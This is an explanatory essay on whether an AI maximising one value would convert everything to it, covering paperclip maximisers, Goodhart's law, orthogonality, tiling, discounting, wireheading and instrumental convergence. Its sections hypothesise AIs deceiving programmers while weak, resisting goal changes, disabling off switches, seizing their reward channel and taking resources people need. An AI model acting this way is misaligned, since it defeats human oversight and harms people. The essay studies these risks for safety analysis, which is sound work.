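# Value maximisation and AI catastrophe: must a maximiser of one value convert everything to it?

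## What is the worry about an AI that maximises a single value?

In AI research, maximising a value means choosing whatever action scores highest by some fixed standard. Since the early 2000s a number of philosophers and AI researchers have argued that a powerful enough machine that does this would be lethal under nearly any standard its builders might give it. Their best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which eventually turns the Earth, its inhabitants and then much of space into them. The paperclips stand for any goal that is worthless to people, and the story is meant to show that a machine could destroy everything people value without any malice.

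The argument uses terms from economics and decision theory. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A chess program's could simply give one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A paperclip maximiser choosing between 100 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 300 or none would always take the gamble, because it yields 150 paperclips on average.

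Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a persistent advocate of the argument, explains such an agent using two factual questions in MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018): how many paperclips would result from a given policy, and which policy leads to a very large number of them? A system that keeps working out the answers and acts on them is a paperclip maximiser, and it doesn't have to judge whether paperclips are good.

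People seldom manage to write down exactly what they want, so they use a stand-in, or proxy. The manager of a call centre wants customers' problems solved. This is the true utility, meaning how good an outcome is by the standard of the people the system is meant to serve. Solved problems are hard to count, so the manager counts calls closed per hour. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process pushes towards a high score. A chart on the wall applies a little pressure, and customers gain because staff drop the small talk. But if the manager starts dismissing the slowest tenth, staff learn to hang up on anyone with a difficult problem, and the count keeps rising while fewer problems get solved. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once somebody makes it a target. An AI that maximises a proxy has no other motive, and it has far more ways of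 raising its score than the call centre staff do.

### Paperclips, smiling faces and squiggles

The academic version of the story comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It discusses superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom wrote that a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system and end up with a machine whose top goal was to manufacture paperclips. The machine would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal. In a less famous example, the machine might instead bring about a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable today but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

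The example of the smiling faces comes from a response to a real proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their innate values. Yudkowsky replied in a book chapter, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, that a tiny picture of a smiley face might also count as a smile. A superintelligence with such values might then tile the galaxy with molecular smileys. Tiling means filling all reachable space with copies of whatever arrangement of matter scores highest per unit of resources.

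Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this scenario absurd because it requires an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction that even simple neural networks can learn.

In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky granted that telling two images apart is trivial, but deciding which images count as smiles is a different problem. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible images, and 2 to the power of that number ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Suppose an AI is trained on three human smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. A rule that counts only human smiles as positive fits every label, and so does a rule that also counts molecular smileys. The training examples include no molecular smileys, so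 the labels don't distinguish between the two rules, and which one the AI learns depends on how it happens to generalise.

The essay's other argument is better because it ends in disaster even if we grant Hibbard a perfect recogniser. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it can wire human faces into a permanent smile and start making copies. A reader commenting under the essay argued that if utility rises in proportion to the number of smiles, the few that come from pleased programmers count for little compared with those the AI could make later, so its main reason to behave well early on would be to trick the programmers. Hibbard is probably right that a superintelligence would know a smiley from a face, but its goal might not depend on the difference.

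It is unclear whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom first thought of the paperclip example. Yudkowsky mentioned a machine devoted to making infinitely many paperclips on the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. Bostrom presented the 2003 paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, but authors submit such papers months ahead, so the two may have been writing at about the same time. The image was evidently in regular use by February 2004, when Yudkowsky (2004) was arguing on another list, SL4, about an AI "transforming everything in sight into paperclips". In 2018 Yudkowsky told Harris "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 for an earlier message, and none has surfaced. The credit also varies between versions of a much-copied encyclopedia entry, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022). One version credits Bostrom, while the edit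 history at the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, shows that the credit first went to conversations between the two men and later to Yudkowsky alone.

The priority dispute matters because the two men meant different things by the example. In the popular retelling, a factory owner orders an AI to make paperclips and the AI obeys too well. Yudkowsky rejects this version. According to the MIRI transcript, the worry was always that an AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape like a paperclip. No leading laboratory would be foolish enough to ask for paperclips, but nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal and make it keep that goal, so builders who aim at something sensible get something arbitrary. Specialists call a badly chosen goal an outer alignment failure, and a goal that training produces in place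 of the chosen one an inner alignment failure. To stop the confusion, the Alignment Forum's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* renamed the hypothetical AI after a meaningless molecular squiggle.

Yudkowsky repeated his complaint on Twitter in October 2022, baffling at least one reader who had seen the popular version everywhere. In the discussion that followed, *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* (2022), one participant offered an intermediate reading, that people must be insanely precise in what they ask for or the AI will "Goodhart" the request. Another worried that readers would rightly dismiss the idea of anyone building a paperclip maximiser and then wrongly dismiss the risk along with it. Whether the goal comes from a foolish order or arises at random in training matters a great deal for remedies, since careful wording helps only with the first. It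 matters less for what a maximiser would do, which depends on the goal rather than its origin.

### The argument in five premises

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gave the current short version of the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025. He said that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The full argument has five premises.

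1. The AI is a maximiser.
2. Its utility function differs from what people value.
3. That utility function always gives a higher score for more resources.
4. The AI can take those resources, whatever people do to stop it.
5. The outcome that scores highest by its utility function holds almost nothing that people value.

If all five premises hold, the AI converts everything it can reach into something close to worthless. Three of them are enough for total conversion: the AI maximises, it always seeks more resources, and it has the power to take them. The other two, which concern its goal, make the conversion a catastrophe. An AI with exactly the right goal might also use everything within reach, but people would have no reason to complain.

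In the Bankless podcast's *Full Transcript* (2023), Yudkowsky defends the prediction by analogy with chess. We can predict that Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, will win without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, he argues, if everyone were still alive after a superintelligence had done its work, it would prefer some other state in which the atoms of people and their farms were put to a use it valued more. This is a good argument for anyone who already accepts that the AI resembles Stockfish in judging its options by one fixed standard and choosing the best.

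Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubts this, and his doubts concern premise 1. In his written debate with Yudkowsky, he complained that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on a powerful abstraction, optimisation applied repeatedly to itself, and had paid too little attention to how messy such abstractions become in practice. He also asked what Yudkowsky meant by a utility function.

Premise 2, that the AI's goal will differ from ours, attracts the most criticism. Harris reported that the physicist David Deutsch thinks of future AIs as humanity's children, whose values will grow out of ours with no sudden break. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), argued that aligning an AI with human wishes is much easier than Yudkowsky claims. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, which discusses the smiling faces under the heading "The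 Smiley Tiling Berserker", questions whether a machine that behaves in such ways deserves to be called intelligent.

The standard reply to that last complaint is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky supports the thesis with a thought experiment in which a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would find very effective ways of making paperclips, and would still harvest food and do science along the way. A machine that pursued paperclips for their own sake could be just as competent. Even the economist Bryan Caplan, whom Yudkowsky once challenged to say which step of the argument was wrong, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016).

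But orthogonality shows only that a clever machine with an alien goal is possible, and Premise 2 needs it to be likely. Yudkowsky has two further arguments for that. The first is that possible minds vary enormously. In the chapter that introduced the smiling faces, Yudkowsky (2006) placed all of humanity in a tiny corner of the space of possible minds and guessed that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. This variety is weaker evidence than it seems, since engineers do not pick minds from that space at random. The second argument draws on evolution. Natural selection optimised humans only for copying their genes, yet humans use condoms. It also gave them a taste for sugar, salt and fat, which was a fair proxy for nourishment until people invented foods such as ice cream. This is a real case of a process that selected for one goal and produced another,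 but it is only one case, and Yudkowsky expects gradient descent, the method by which engineers train today's AIs, to behave differently from natural selection (worse, in his view).

None of these critics mainly targets premise 3, the endless appetite for resources. The obvious objection to it is that a real AI would want many things, most of them in modest amounts. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in a footnote to *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that wants to make tiny titanium cubes and has many other complicated preferences, nearly all of which are satisfied after it uses a few stars' worth of energy. If its preference for cubes is never satisfied, they argue, it would still use every other star to make cubes. The example leaves open which goals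 can never be satisfied.

The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson objects to premise 4, the AI's power to take what it wants. He told Harris that if an AI started making too many paperclips, one could unplug it or shoot it. Yudkowsky replied that Tyson should imagine being the one in the box, cleverer than the person with the gun, and ask whether he would begin by announcing his demands. That seems a sufficient answer. The economist Robin Hanson raises a stronger objection in his debate with Yudkowsky. He imagines a company, UberTool, that claims to be about to "take over the world" because its costs will soon be low enough to dominate most industries, and asks what could convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. This is harder to answer because getting far ahead of every rival at once is much more difficult for a cunning machine than getting round an off switch.

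Hibbard's real disagreement with Yudkowsky is over premise 5, the one remaining. Hibbard expects the outcome that ranks best under a goal learned from human happiness to contain happy humans. The Alignment Forum entry collects examples that support the premise. An AI whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could vaporise everyone who might get it. An AI set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might turn all available mass into computers. These goals leave out nearly everything people care about, so they make the premise look easy to accept. The premise is much less obvious for a goal that leaves out only one thing. In that case it depends on value fragility, the claim that a future optimised hard for values slightly different from one's own is worth little by one's own values.

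### Three ways the line could be sharp

Harris summed up Deutsch's position as saying that there is no cliff. A cliff here is a sharp drop on a graph with the value of the future on the vertical axis. Whether there is one depends on the variable on the horizontal axis, and writers on this subject have used at least three different ones, often without saying so.

The first is error in the goal, where the AI stays equally powerful while its utility function becomes gradually more wrong. The Alignment Forum entry describes a cliff of this kind, warning that "seemingly small deviations could result in losing most of the value". Bostrom's false utopia also belongs here, since its goal gets most things right but leaves out something essential. One difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two goals are. For example, a smile and a happy person look similar in a photograph,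 but a galaxy filled with smiles would be very different from one filled with happy people.

One can also keep the goal fixed and increase the optimisation pressure. Hibbard's machine, as Yudkowsky describes it, has the same flawed goal throughout, but is useful while it is weak and ruinous once it is strong. Here a sharp line means that true utility rises with the proxy for a while and then collapses, perhaps with little warning. Tests on a weak system would give no information about where the collapse begins.

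Lastly, there is the weight the AI puts on human good. Suppose its utility function is a mixture, with weight *w* on what is good for people and weight 1 − *w* on paperclips, and let *s* be the share of all resources that it spends on people. If both parts are linear in resources, so that each further unit is worth as much as the last, and both are equally cheap to produce, the AI maximises

*U* = *w* · *s* + (1 − *w*) · (1 − *s*).

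The best choice is always all or nothing. People get everything at a weight of 51 per cent and nothing at 49 per cent. If human good instead grows with the logarithm of people's share, each doubling of the share adds the same amount. The first term becomes *w* · log *s*, and for any weight below a half the best share is *w* / (1 − *w*). The best share then has no sudden jump as the weight changes, and a weight of one in a thousand gives people about a thousandth of everything.

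Bostrom remarked in 2003 that if the benefits of superintelligence are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a person a very long and very good life. He was discussing how to divide the benefits of a friendly AI among people, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI that has mainly other goals. On the logarithmic assumption, an AI that put a thousandth of its weight on a correct picture of human good could leave people far better off than one that put all its weight on smiles.

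## Which goals lead a maximiser to convert everything it can reach?

In the paperclip story, an AI uses up everything within reach and turns it all into copies of one thing. These two predictions need separate arguments, because many goals would lead a maximiser to use everything, but only some of those goals would lead it to make copies of one thing.

### Why a maximiser might repeat one arrangement

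Imagine dividing all the matter an AI can reach into small parcels, and suppose its goal has four properties:

- The total value is the sum of the values of the parcels, and what happens in one parcel doesn't change the value of another.
- All places and times count equally.
- The value never runs out, so the trillionth good parcel adds as much as the first.
- One arrangement of matter yields more value per kilogram than any other.

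Let *r* be that highest yield and *M* the total mass. No kilogram can contribute more than *r*, so no plan can score more than *r* × *M*. The AI reaches that score only by putting every kilogram into the best arrangement. If any of the mass were in something else, such as a forest or a family, the AI could raise its score by taking that thing apart and building another copy of the best arrangement. The optimum is therefore tiling, with the same arrangement everywhere.

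A benevolent maximiser with linear values would convert everything it could reach just as thoroughly as one that made paperclips, because this derivation doesn't depend on the arrangement being worthless. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill derive the same result for human moral views in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. On any moral view that is linear in resources, they argue, the best future recreates one "value-efficient" arrangement as many times as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Utilitarians who count only pleasure call theirs hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, so on a linear view an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what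 was possible.

Tiling is fairly easy to prevent with a goal that rewards variety and gives no score for a second copy of anything. An AI with that goal would never repeat itself, but it would still use everything. A string of 300 binary digits can take about 10⁹⁰ different forms, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the AI would run out of matter long before it ran out of new patterns. The patterns needn't be interesting, because different strings of random digits would satisfy a goal that rewarded only difference.

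The parcels might also affect one another's value. For example, an AI that wanted the largest possible computer would build one machine instead of many small ones. *No Easy Eutopia* acknowledges in a footnote that a civilisation with twice the resources might achieve more than twice the value, because of specialisation and trade, but assumes that this effect fades at very large scales. If it didn't fade, there would be no best small tile, since a bigger one would always be better. If two arrangements tied for best, the AI could mix them. And since hydrogen and iron are suited to building different things, a real tiling would probably be patchy, but in all these cases nothing would be left for people.

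The other two properties do limit how much the AI takes. An AI that cared only about the state of one building would have no direct use for the rest of the world, though it might still want materials and guards. Goals that run out, or that give the near future more weight than the distant future, need more careful analysis.

A paperclip maximiser has all four properties by construction, and the example includes other assumptions that are easy to miss. The AI wants only one thing, whereas a person wants hundreds. It wants a small object that is easy to copy, so the result seems boring as well as terrible. It cares only about outcomes, so it follows no rules about how to reach them, such as a rule against stealing. It also pursues its goal as far as it can, whereas a person who likes paperclips might be satisfied with one box. None of these assumptions follows from the AI being clever, and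 each could be false of a real AI while the others were true.

### Splitting one unit of resources

The effect of linearity is easiest to see when an AI divides its resources between two goods. Suppose it controls one unit and gives *x* to its own good and *y* to human good, with *x* + *y* = 1. Let *w* be the weight it puts on human good relative to its own.

A linear AI maximises *x* + *wy*. Since *x* + *y* = 1, this equals 1 + (*w* − 1)*y*, so the AI gives people everything if *w* is above 1 and nothing if *w* is below 1, even at 0.99. The linear mixture of human good and paperclips produced the same all-or-nothing split.

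Now suppose both goods are logarithmic, so that it maximises log *x* + *w* log *y*. An extra sliver of resources adds 1/*x* per unit on the AI's side and *w*/*y* on the human side. The AI does best by moving resources across until the two are equal, which gives

*y* = *w* / (1 + *w*).

With *w* = 0.01, people get just under 1 per cent of everything. With *w* = 0.99 they get almost half.

Both AIs fully maximise, since each finds the single best split. The sharp line comes from linearity. A linear AI values each extra unit of its own good as much as the last, so it never has a reason to switch to the next best thing. The logarithmic goal isn't exotic. Its best split also maximises the product *x* · *y*^*w*, so anyone who thinks a good outcome needs several ingredients, and is ruined if one is missing, has roughly this kind of goal.

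A similar result appears in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which considers a robot dividing a resource between two people. The robot's objective gives extra weight to whoever has less power. If the resource gives each person constant or diminishing returns in power, the robot divides it evenly. If the returns increase sharply enough, the robot may give most or all of the resource to one person.

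Whether an AI with diminishing returns would share depends a lot on which good has the diminishing returns, as the other two combinations show.

| What the AI maximises | People's share at *w* = 0.01 | At *w* = 0.5 | At *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *wy* | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| log *x* + *wy* | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| *x* + *w* log *y* | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| log *x* + *w* log *y* | 1% | 33% | 67% |

People get nothing whenever their first small amount of resources would add less to the AI's score than the same amount adds as the last part of the AI's own share. A logarithmic human good prevents this because people's first small amount adds enormously to the score. If only the AI's own good is logarithmic, people still get nothing when their good has a low weight, because the last part of the AI's share still adds more. Diminishing returns on the AI's side can protect people at such weights only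 if the value of extra resources to the AI levels off much more completely than a logarithm does.

One per cent of everything would be a very large amount. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky puts the Earth's share of the Sun's output at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If there were only the Sun's output to divide, a weight of about one part in two billion would be enough for the doubly logarithmic AI to leave the Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky, however, uses the figure to argue that a superintelligence would not give up even that little.

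The logarithm is a generous assumption, though, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an AI with logarithmic concern for people would treat leaving them with nothing as infinitely bad. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, instead values a human share *y* at 1 − *e*^(−*sy*), where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. This value rises quickly and then levels off, but even the first small share adds only a finite amount. The AI's own goal is linear and yields κ for each unit of resources. Its utility function puts a weight of α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own output.

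Mohseni then asks what α would leave people as well off as they were before AI, given that the AI no longer needs their work and has all the bargaining power. With this curve, the answer is κ / (κ + 0.37*s*). If κ and *s* are equal, the AI must put 73 per cent of its weight on people. If κ is a hundred times larger than *s*, it must put 99.6 per cent. Mohseni warns that such figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. In any units, though, the required weight approaches 100 per cent as the AI gets better at turning resources into whatever it wants.

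That result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which Mohseni allows could be false. If the AI's goal is satiable, or if human productivity grows as fast as the AI's, the required weight stays below some fixed level short of 100 per cent. So we can't tell from the percentage alone whether a 1 per cent weight on human good would make people rich or do nothing for them.

### When only one want is endless

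Real goals are likely to be mixtures, like that of the AI that spent its spare stars on titanium cubes. Suppose an AI has a hundred modest wants, each worth the natural logarithm of the number of stars devoted to it, and one linear want worth a thousandth of a point per star. At first the linear want seems the least important, because a star adds about a thousand times as much value when devoted to any other want. The AI will supply each modest want until the next star would add less than a thousandth of a point, which happens at 1,000 stars, so all hundred take 100,000 stars. If the AI can reach 10²² stars, the linear want gets the rest, which is all but one part in 10¹⁷.

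The part of a mixed goal that can use the most resources therefore ends up with nearly all of them, however little weight it has. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They point out that a person's desire for oxygen is satiable, and nobody hoards ever more canisters of it. But if the person also has an insatiable desire to improve the world, their desires as a whole are insatiable. They also argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can never be fully satisfied.

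This last claim is plausible. If each want had an independent 1 per cent chance of being insatiable, an AI with a hundred wants would have a 63 per cent chance of having at least one insatiable want, and an AI with five hundred would have a 99 per cent chance. But nobody knows the real chance per want, and wants produced by the same training process are unlikely to be independent, so it remains a guess that a given AI would have any insatiable wants.

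The oxygen example also supports a more hopeful conclusion than the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw from it. Someone with an endless desire to improve the world still breathes. In the arithmetic above, nearly all the stars go to the linear want, but each modest want still gets 1,000, and would get no fewer if the linear want had twice as many. If people's welfare were one of the hundred modest wants, people would have 1,000 stars, which is a vast amount even though it is a tiny share. That would require the AI to care about people's welfare and to have roughly the right idea of what is good for them. A messy goal is more likely to include people by luck, and also more likely to include something endless.

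### Asking for a million paperclips

Giving a maximiser a fixed target may not limit how much it converts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an AI told to make one million paperclips and then stop might not stop, because a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability" to having failed. It might have miscounted, or its memory might be faulty. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, its expected utility equals its probability of success. At 99.9 per cent, one more recount might raise that to 99.95 per cent, and the goal gives the AI no reason to avoid recounting again after that. The AI would go on building counting machines and better sensors for as long as they raised the probability at all. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives a version in which the AI has only ten paperclips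 to count.

Even a goal with a limited target can lead a maximiser to convert everything it can reach, because it can keep using resources to protect what it has achieved. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could still spend energy making more certain that the car was red and building defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. They argue that an AI with one thing to protect until the end of time would prefer to use the universe's resources for fortifications, in case distant aliens turned up millions of years later.

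The logic is sound, but it depends on extra checking having no downside at all. Suppose the AI starts with a doubt of one in a thousand, and each recount halves the doubt but loses a billionth of the value of success. The nineteenth recount gains about two billionths, so the AI carries it out. The twentieth would gain slightly less than one billionth, so the AI stops. If each recount lost a million times less value, the AI would do only twenty more. The result is less reassuring if doubt shrinks slowly. If the AI has to double its total effort to halve its doubt, it stops at 1,000 units of effort, and making the loss per unit a million times smaller would raise that to a million units.

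Several things could give the AI a reason to stop. Bostrom makes an exception for goals that also penalise very wide-ranging effects on the world. The AI could also want something else that needs the same resources, although if that want were endless, the AI would use whatever was left over from counting to pursue it. Another reason is the danger of provoking people. An AI that had to supply a million paperclips every year would have good reason not to start a war over last year's count, since the war would threaten next year's delivery much more than a miscount would. A deadline would instead limit how long the AI had a reason to act. If the goal is for a million paperclips to exist at midnight tonight, the AI has no reason to do anything after midnight, and nothing it launches beforehand could get anywhere near another star. A powerful enough AI could still do a lot of damage on Earth before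 midnight. Whether engineers could reliably make an AI easily satisfied in any of these ways is a separate problem.

Unlike a fixed target, a ceiling that the score approaches but never reaches does not by itself change how much the AI makes. If nothing else were at stake, an AI that maximised the logarithm of the number of paperclips would also make exactly as many as one that maximised the number. Diminishing returns matter only when the AI has something to lose. Suppose an AI already holds one star and gets from it 99 per cent of all the value it could ever have. It could try to seize the other 10²² stars, with a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. Success would add one percentage point and failure would take away ninety-nine, so it would not try. An AI that valued every star equally would take the gamble.

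Some goals with a ceiling are linear in practice. Forethought makes this point about moral views that put an upper limit on the value of the whole universe. If the universe is enormous and contains many other civilisations, anything humanity does changes the total by a tiny amount, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a tiny stretch. The same is true of an AI whose score levels off at around 10⁴⁰ paperclips when it can make only 10³⁷. Across the range it can reach, its score departs from a straight line by about 0.05%. A ceiling can hold an AI back only if it applies to what the AI itself brings about and is low enough for the AI to get close to it.

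### Impatient maximisers

An AI might care more about the near future than the distant one. Economists call this discounting. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a paperclip next year is worth 1 per cent less than one now.

Discounting has to compete with the growth of whatever the AI controls. In the model of space settlement in Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the potential value of a civilisation grows as the cube of time, because settlers moving outwards in all directions gain access to an expanding sphere. If an AI discounts continuously at 1 per cent a year, the weight on year *t* is proportional to

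*t*³ · *e*^(−0.01*t*).

The cube of *t* grows at a rate of 3/*t*. This rate falls to 1 per cent, the discount rate, in year 300, so the weight peaks then. About 99 per cent of all the value the AI can expect comes before year 1000. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and the discount factor for anything made there has more than ten thousand zeros after the decimal point.

So distant galaxies hardly matter to an AI that discounts future output even slightly, and the Earth is worth more to it than anything farther away. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a kilogram that the AI can use immediately is worth a hundred years of undiscounted output, while a kilogram that it reaches in year 300 is worth five. That rate shrinks the region worth converting from billions of galaxies to a small part of one, with the Earth and its people in the middle.

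An impatient AI also cares little about the future of what it keeps. In an example adapted from a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia*, an AI discounts future value at 2 per cent a year. In 2100, it would accept losing half a unit of value every year for a million years, starting in 2270, in return for gaining one unit in 2101.

Much higher discount rates do make a difference. At 10 per cent a year the weight peaks at about year 30, and an AI that cared only about the next hour would gain little from building factories it could not finish. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons among features that could make large investments in infrastructure less attractive, along with goals that take few resources to fulfil and an aversion to risk. But impatient AIs may not be the ones that matter in the long run. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why alien civilisations might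 be lying dormant, suggests that high discount rates may rule out projects as slow as interstellar travel, so that only patient civilisations would act on the largest scales. For the same reason, if many AIs differed in patience, the patient ones would end up with the distant galaxies.

An AI might also discount the future because it expects people to switch it off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives a formula for this. An agent that receives a reward *r* at each step, multiplies future rewards by a factor γ per step and faces a probability *p* of shutdown at each step can expect a total of

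*r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

With γ at 0.99 and no risk of shutdown, the total is 100*r*. A 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step cuts it to about 50*r*. In the formula, this risk has the same effect as extra impatience, but the AI can act to reduce it. If it could disable the off switch without loss or danger to itself, it would roughly double its expected reward. A horizon shortened by the risk of shutdown therefore gives an AI a motive to take control.

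### An AI that seizes its own reward

So far, the AI's goal has been about the state of the world. Engineers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to do whatever earns more. A system trained this way might come to pursue the number itself. It could then do best by taking over whatever produces the number, a behaviour researchers call wireheading.

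*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. In ordinary reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but captures the wrong thing, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for a bare floor pushes the rubbish under a rug. A wireheading robot would alter the sensor or overwrite its score. Better wording of the task could help with ordinary reward hacking but not with wireheading. For wireheading, the paper argues for building systems that do not and cannot come to control their own reward signals.

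*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that illustrates the basic argument that such an agent would seize its reward. The agent has access to a "delusion box" that lets it alter its own observations. It can use the box to get the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whereas acting on the world sometimes gives it less, so its average is lower. A reinforcement learner that understands this will choose the box. The paper notes that the arguments fall short of complete proofs.

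In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that learns its goal from observations can't tell whether to pursue the number or the thing the number was supposed to measure. Suppose its operators type in a large reward whenever they like what they see. The agent can suppose that reward depends on the state of the world, or on what someone types. Both explanations make the same predictions as long as nobody interferes with the keyboard, but if the agent seized the keyboard and typed a high number, its reward would go up. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) adds that an ordinary agent uncertain between the two explanations would benefit from trying this experiment, since it could then change its strategy according to the result.

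An AI with a settled goal about the outside world has no such incentive. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI that makes titanium cubes can rewrite its own code, but it would not rewrite itself to enjoy an easier goal, because that would not lead to more cubes. It would not use a delusion box either, because false reports of cubes would not produce any more of them.

The cube-maker would fill space with cubes, but a wireheaded AI would have no reason to fill space with anything, because its reward has a maximum. Once the number is as high as it can go, a second machine showing the same number adds nothing. In principle, the AI could need no more than one computer and a power supply. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* accordingly counts some forms of reward-seeking among the preferences that developers could satisfy with few resources, but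 warns that a vastly more powerful AI with such preferences might still take control.

A reward-maximising AI might convert everything it can reach to keep its reward high. If it adds up its reward over an unlimited future, anything that threatens the computer recording that reward also threatens the total, including people with access to the power supply. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns* notes that successful and stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that, given two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. Most of the matter would then go into defences around the computer. As with the million paperclips, whether the AI ever had enough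 defences would depend on whether adding more had any downside for it.

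## Would a maximiser take what people need, or leave them a share?

A paperclip maximiser might take what people need even if it has nothing against them. The usual argument for this is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. If energy, raw materials and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, an AI will seek them whatever its final goal is, and people depend on much of the energy and raw materials within easy reach.

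### Useful for almost anything

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008 as a list of "basic AI drives". On this argument, a machine that cared only about paperclips would protect itself, because it would expect fewer paperclips in a world without it. It would resist changes to its goal for the same reason, and gather resources because they can be made into paperclips. The same reasoning applies to other goals. Bostrom's 2012 paper, which also stated the orthogonality thesis, made this a general claim and listed five such means: survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of their book's online supplement, compare AIs to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to refuel.

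In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that certain things would be useful to an agent if it had them from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue them. Bostrom conflates the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even the claim about pursuit is too weak to predict a catastrophe. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. To predict a catastrophe, Thorstad argues, one has to show that AIs would want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently. Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism,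 Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that such arguments need an account of what it is for something to promote a goal.

### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to prove the claim about resources. Their model divides the universe into separate regions. At each step, the AI divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one, and some actions yield new resources. Each region's final state has a score, and the AI picks the plan with the highest total score.

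Suppose people live in one region and the AI doesn't care what happens there. Let *u* be the best score it can get from all the other regions without taking anything from the people's region. Suppose also that some course of action in the people's region returns all the resources it uses, plus enough extra for the AI to score more than *u* elsewhere. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from the people's region. This is because a plan that extracts nothing scores at most *u* elsewhere, and the people's region adds the same amount to the total whatever state it is in, so the plan that extracts the extra resources has a higher total score.

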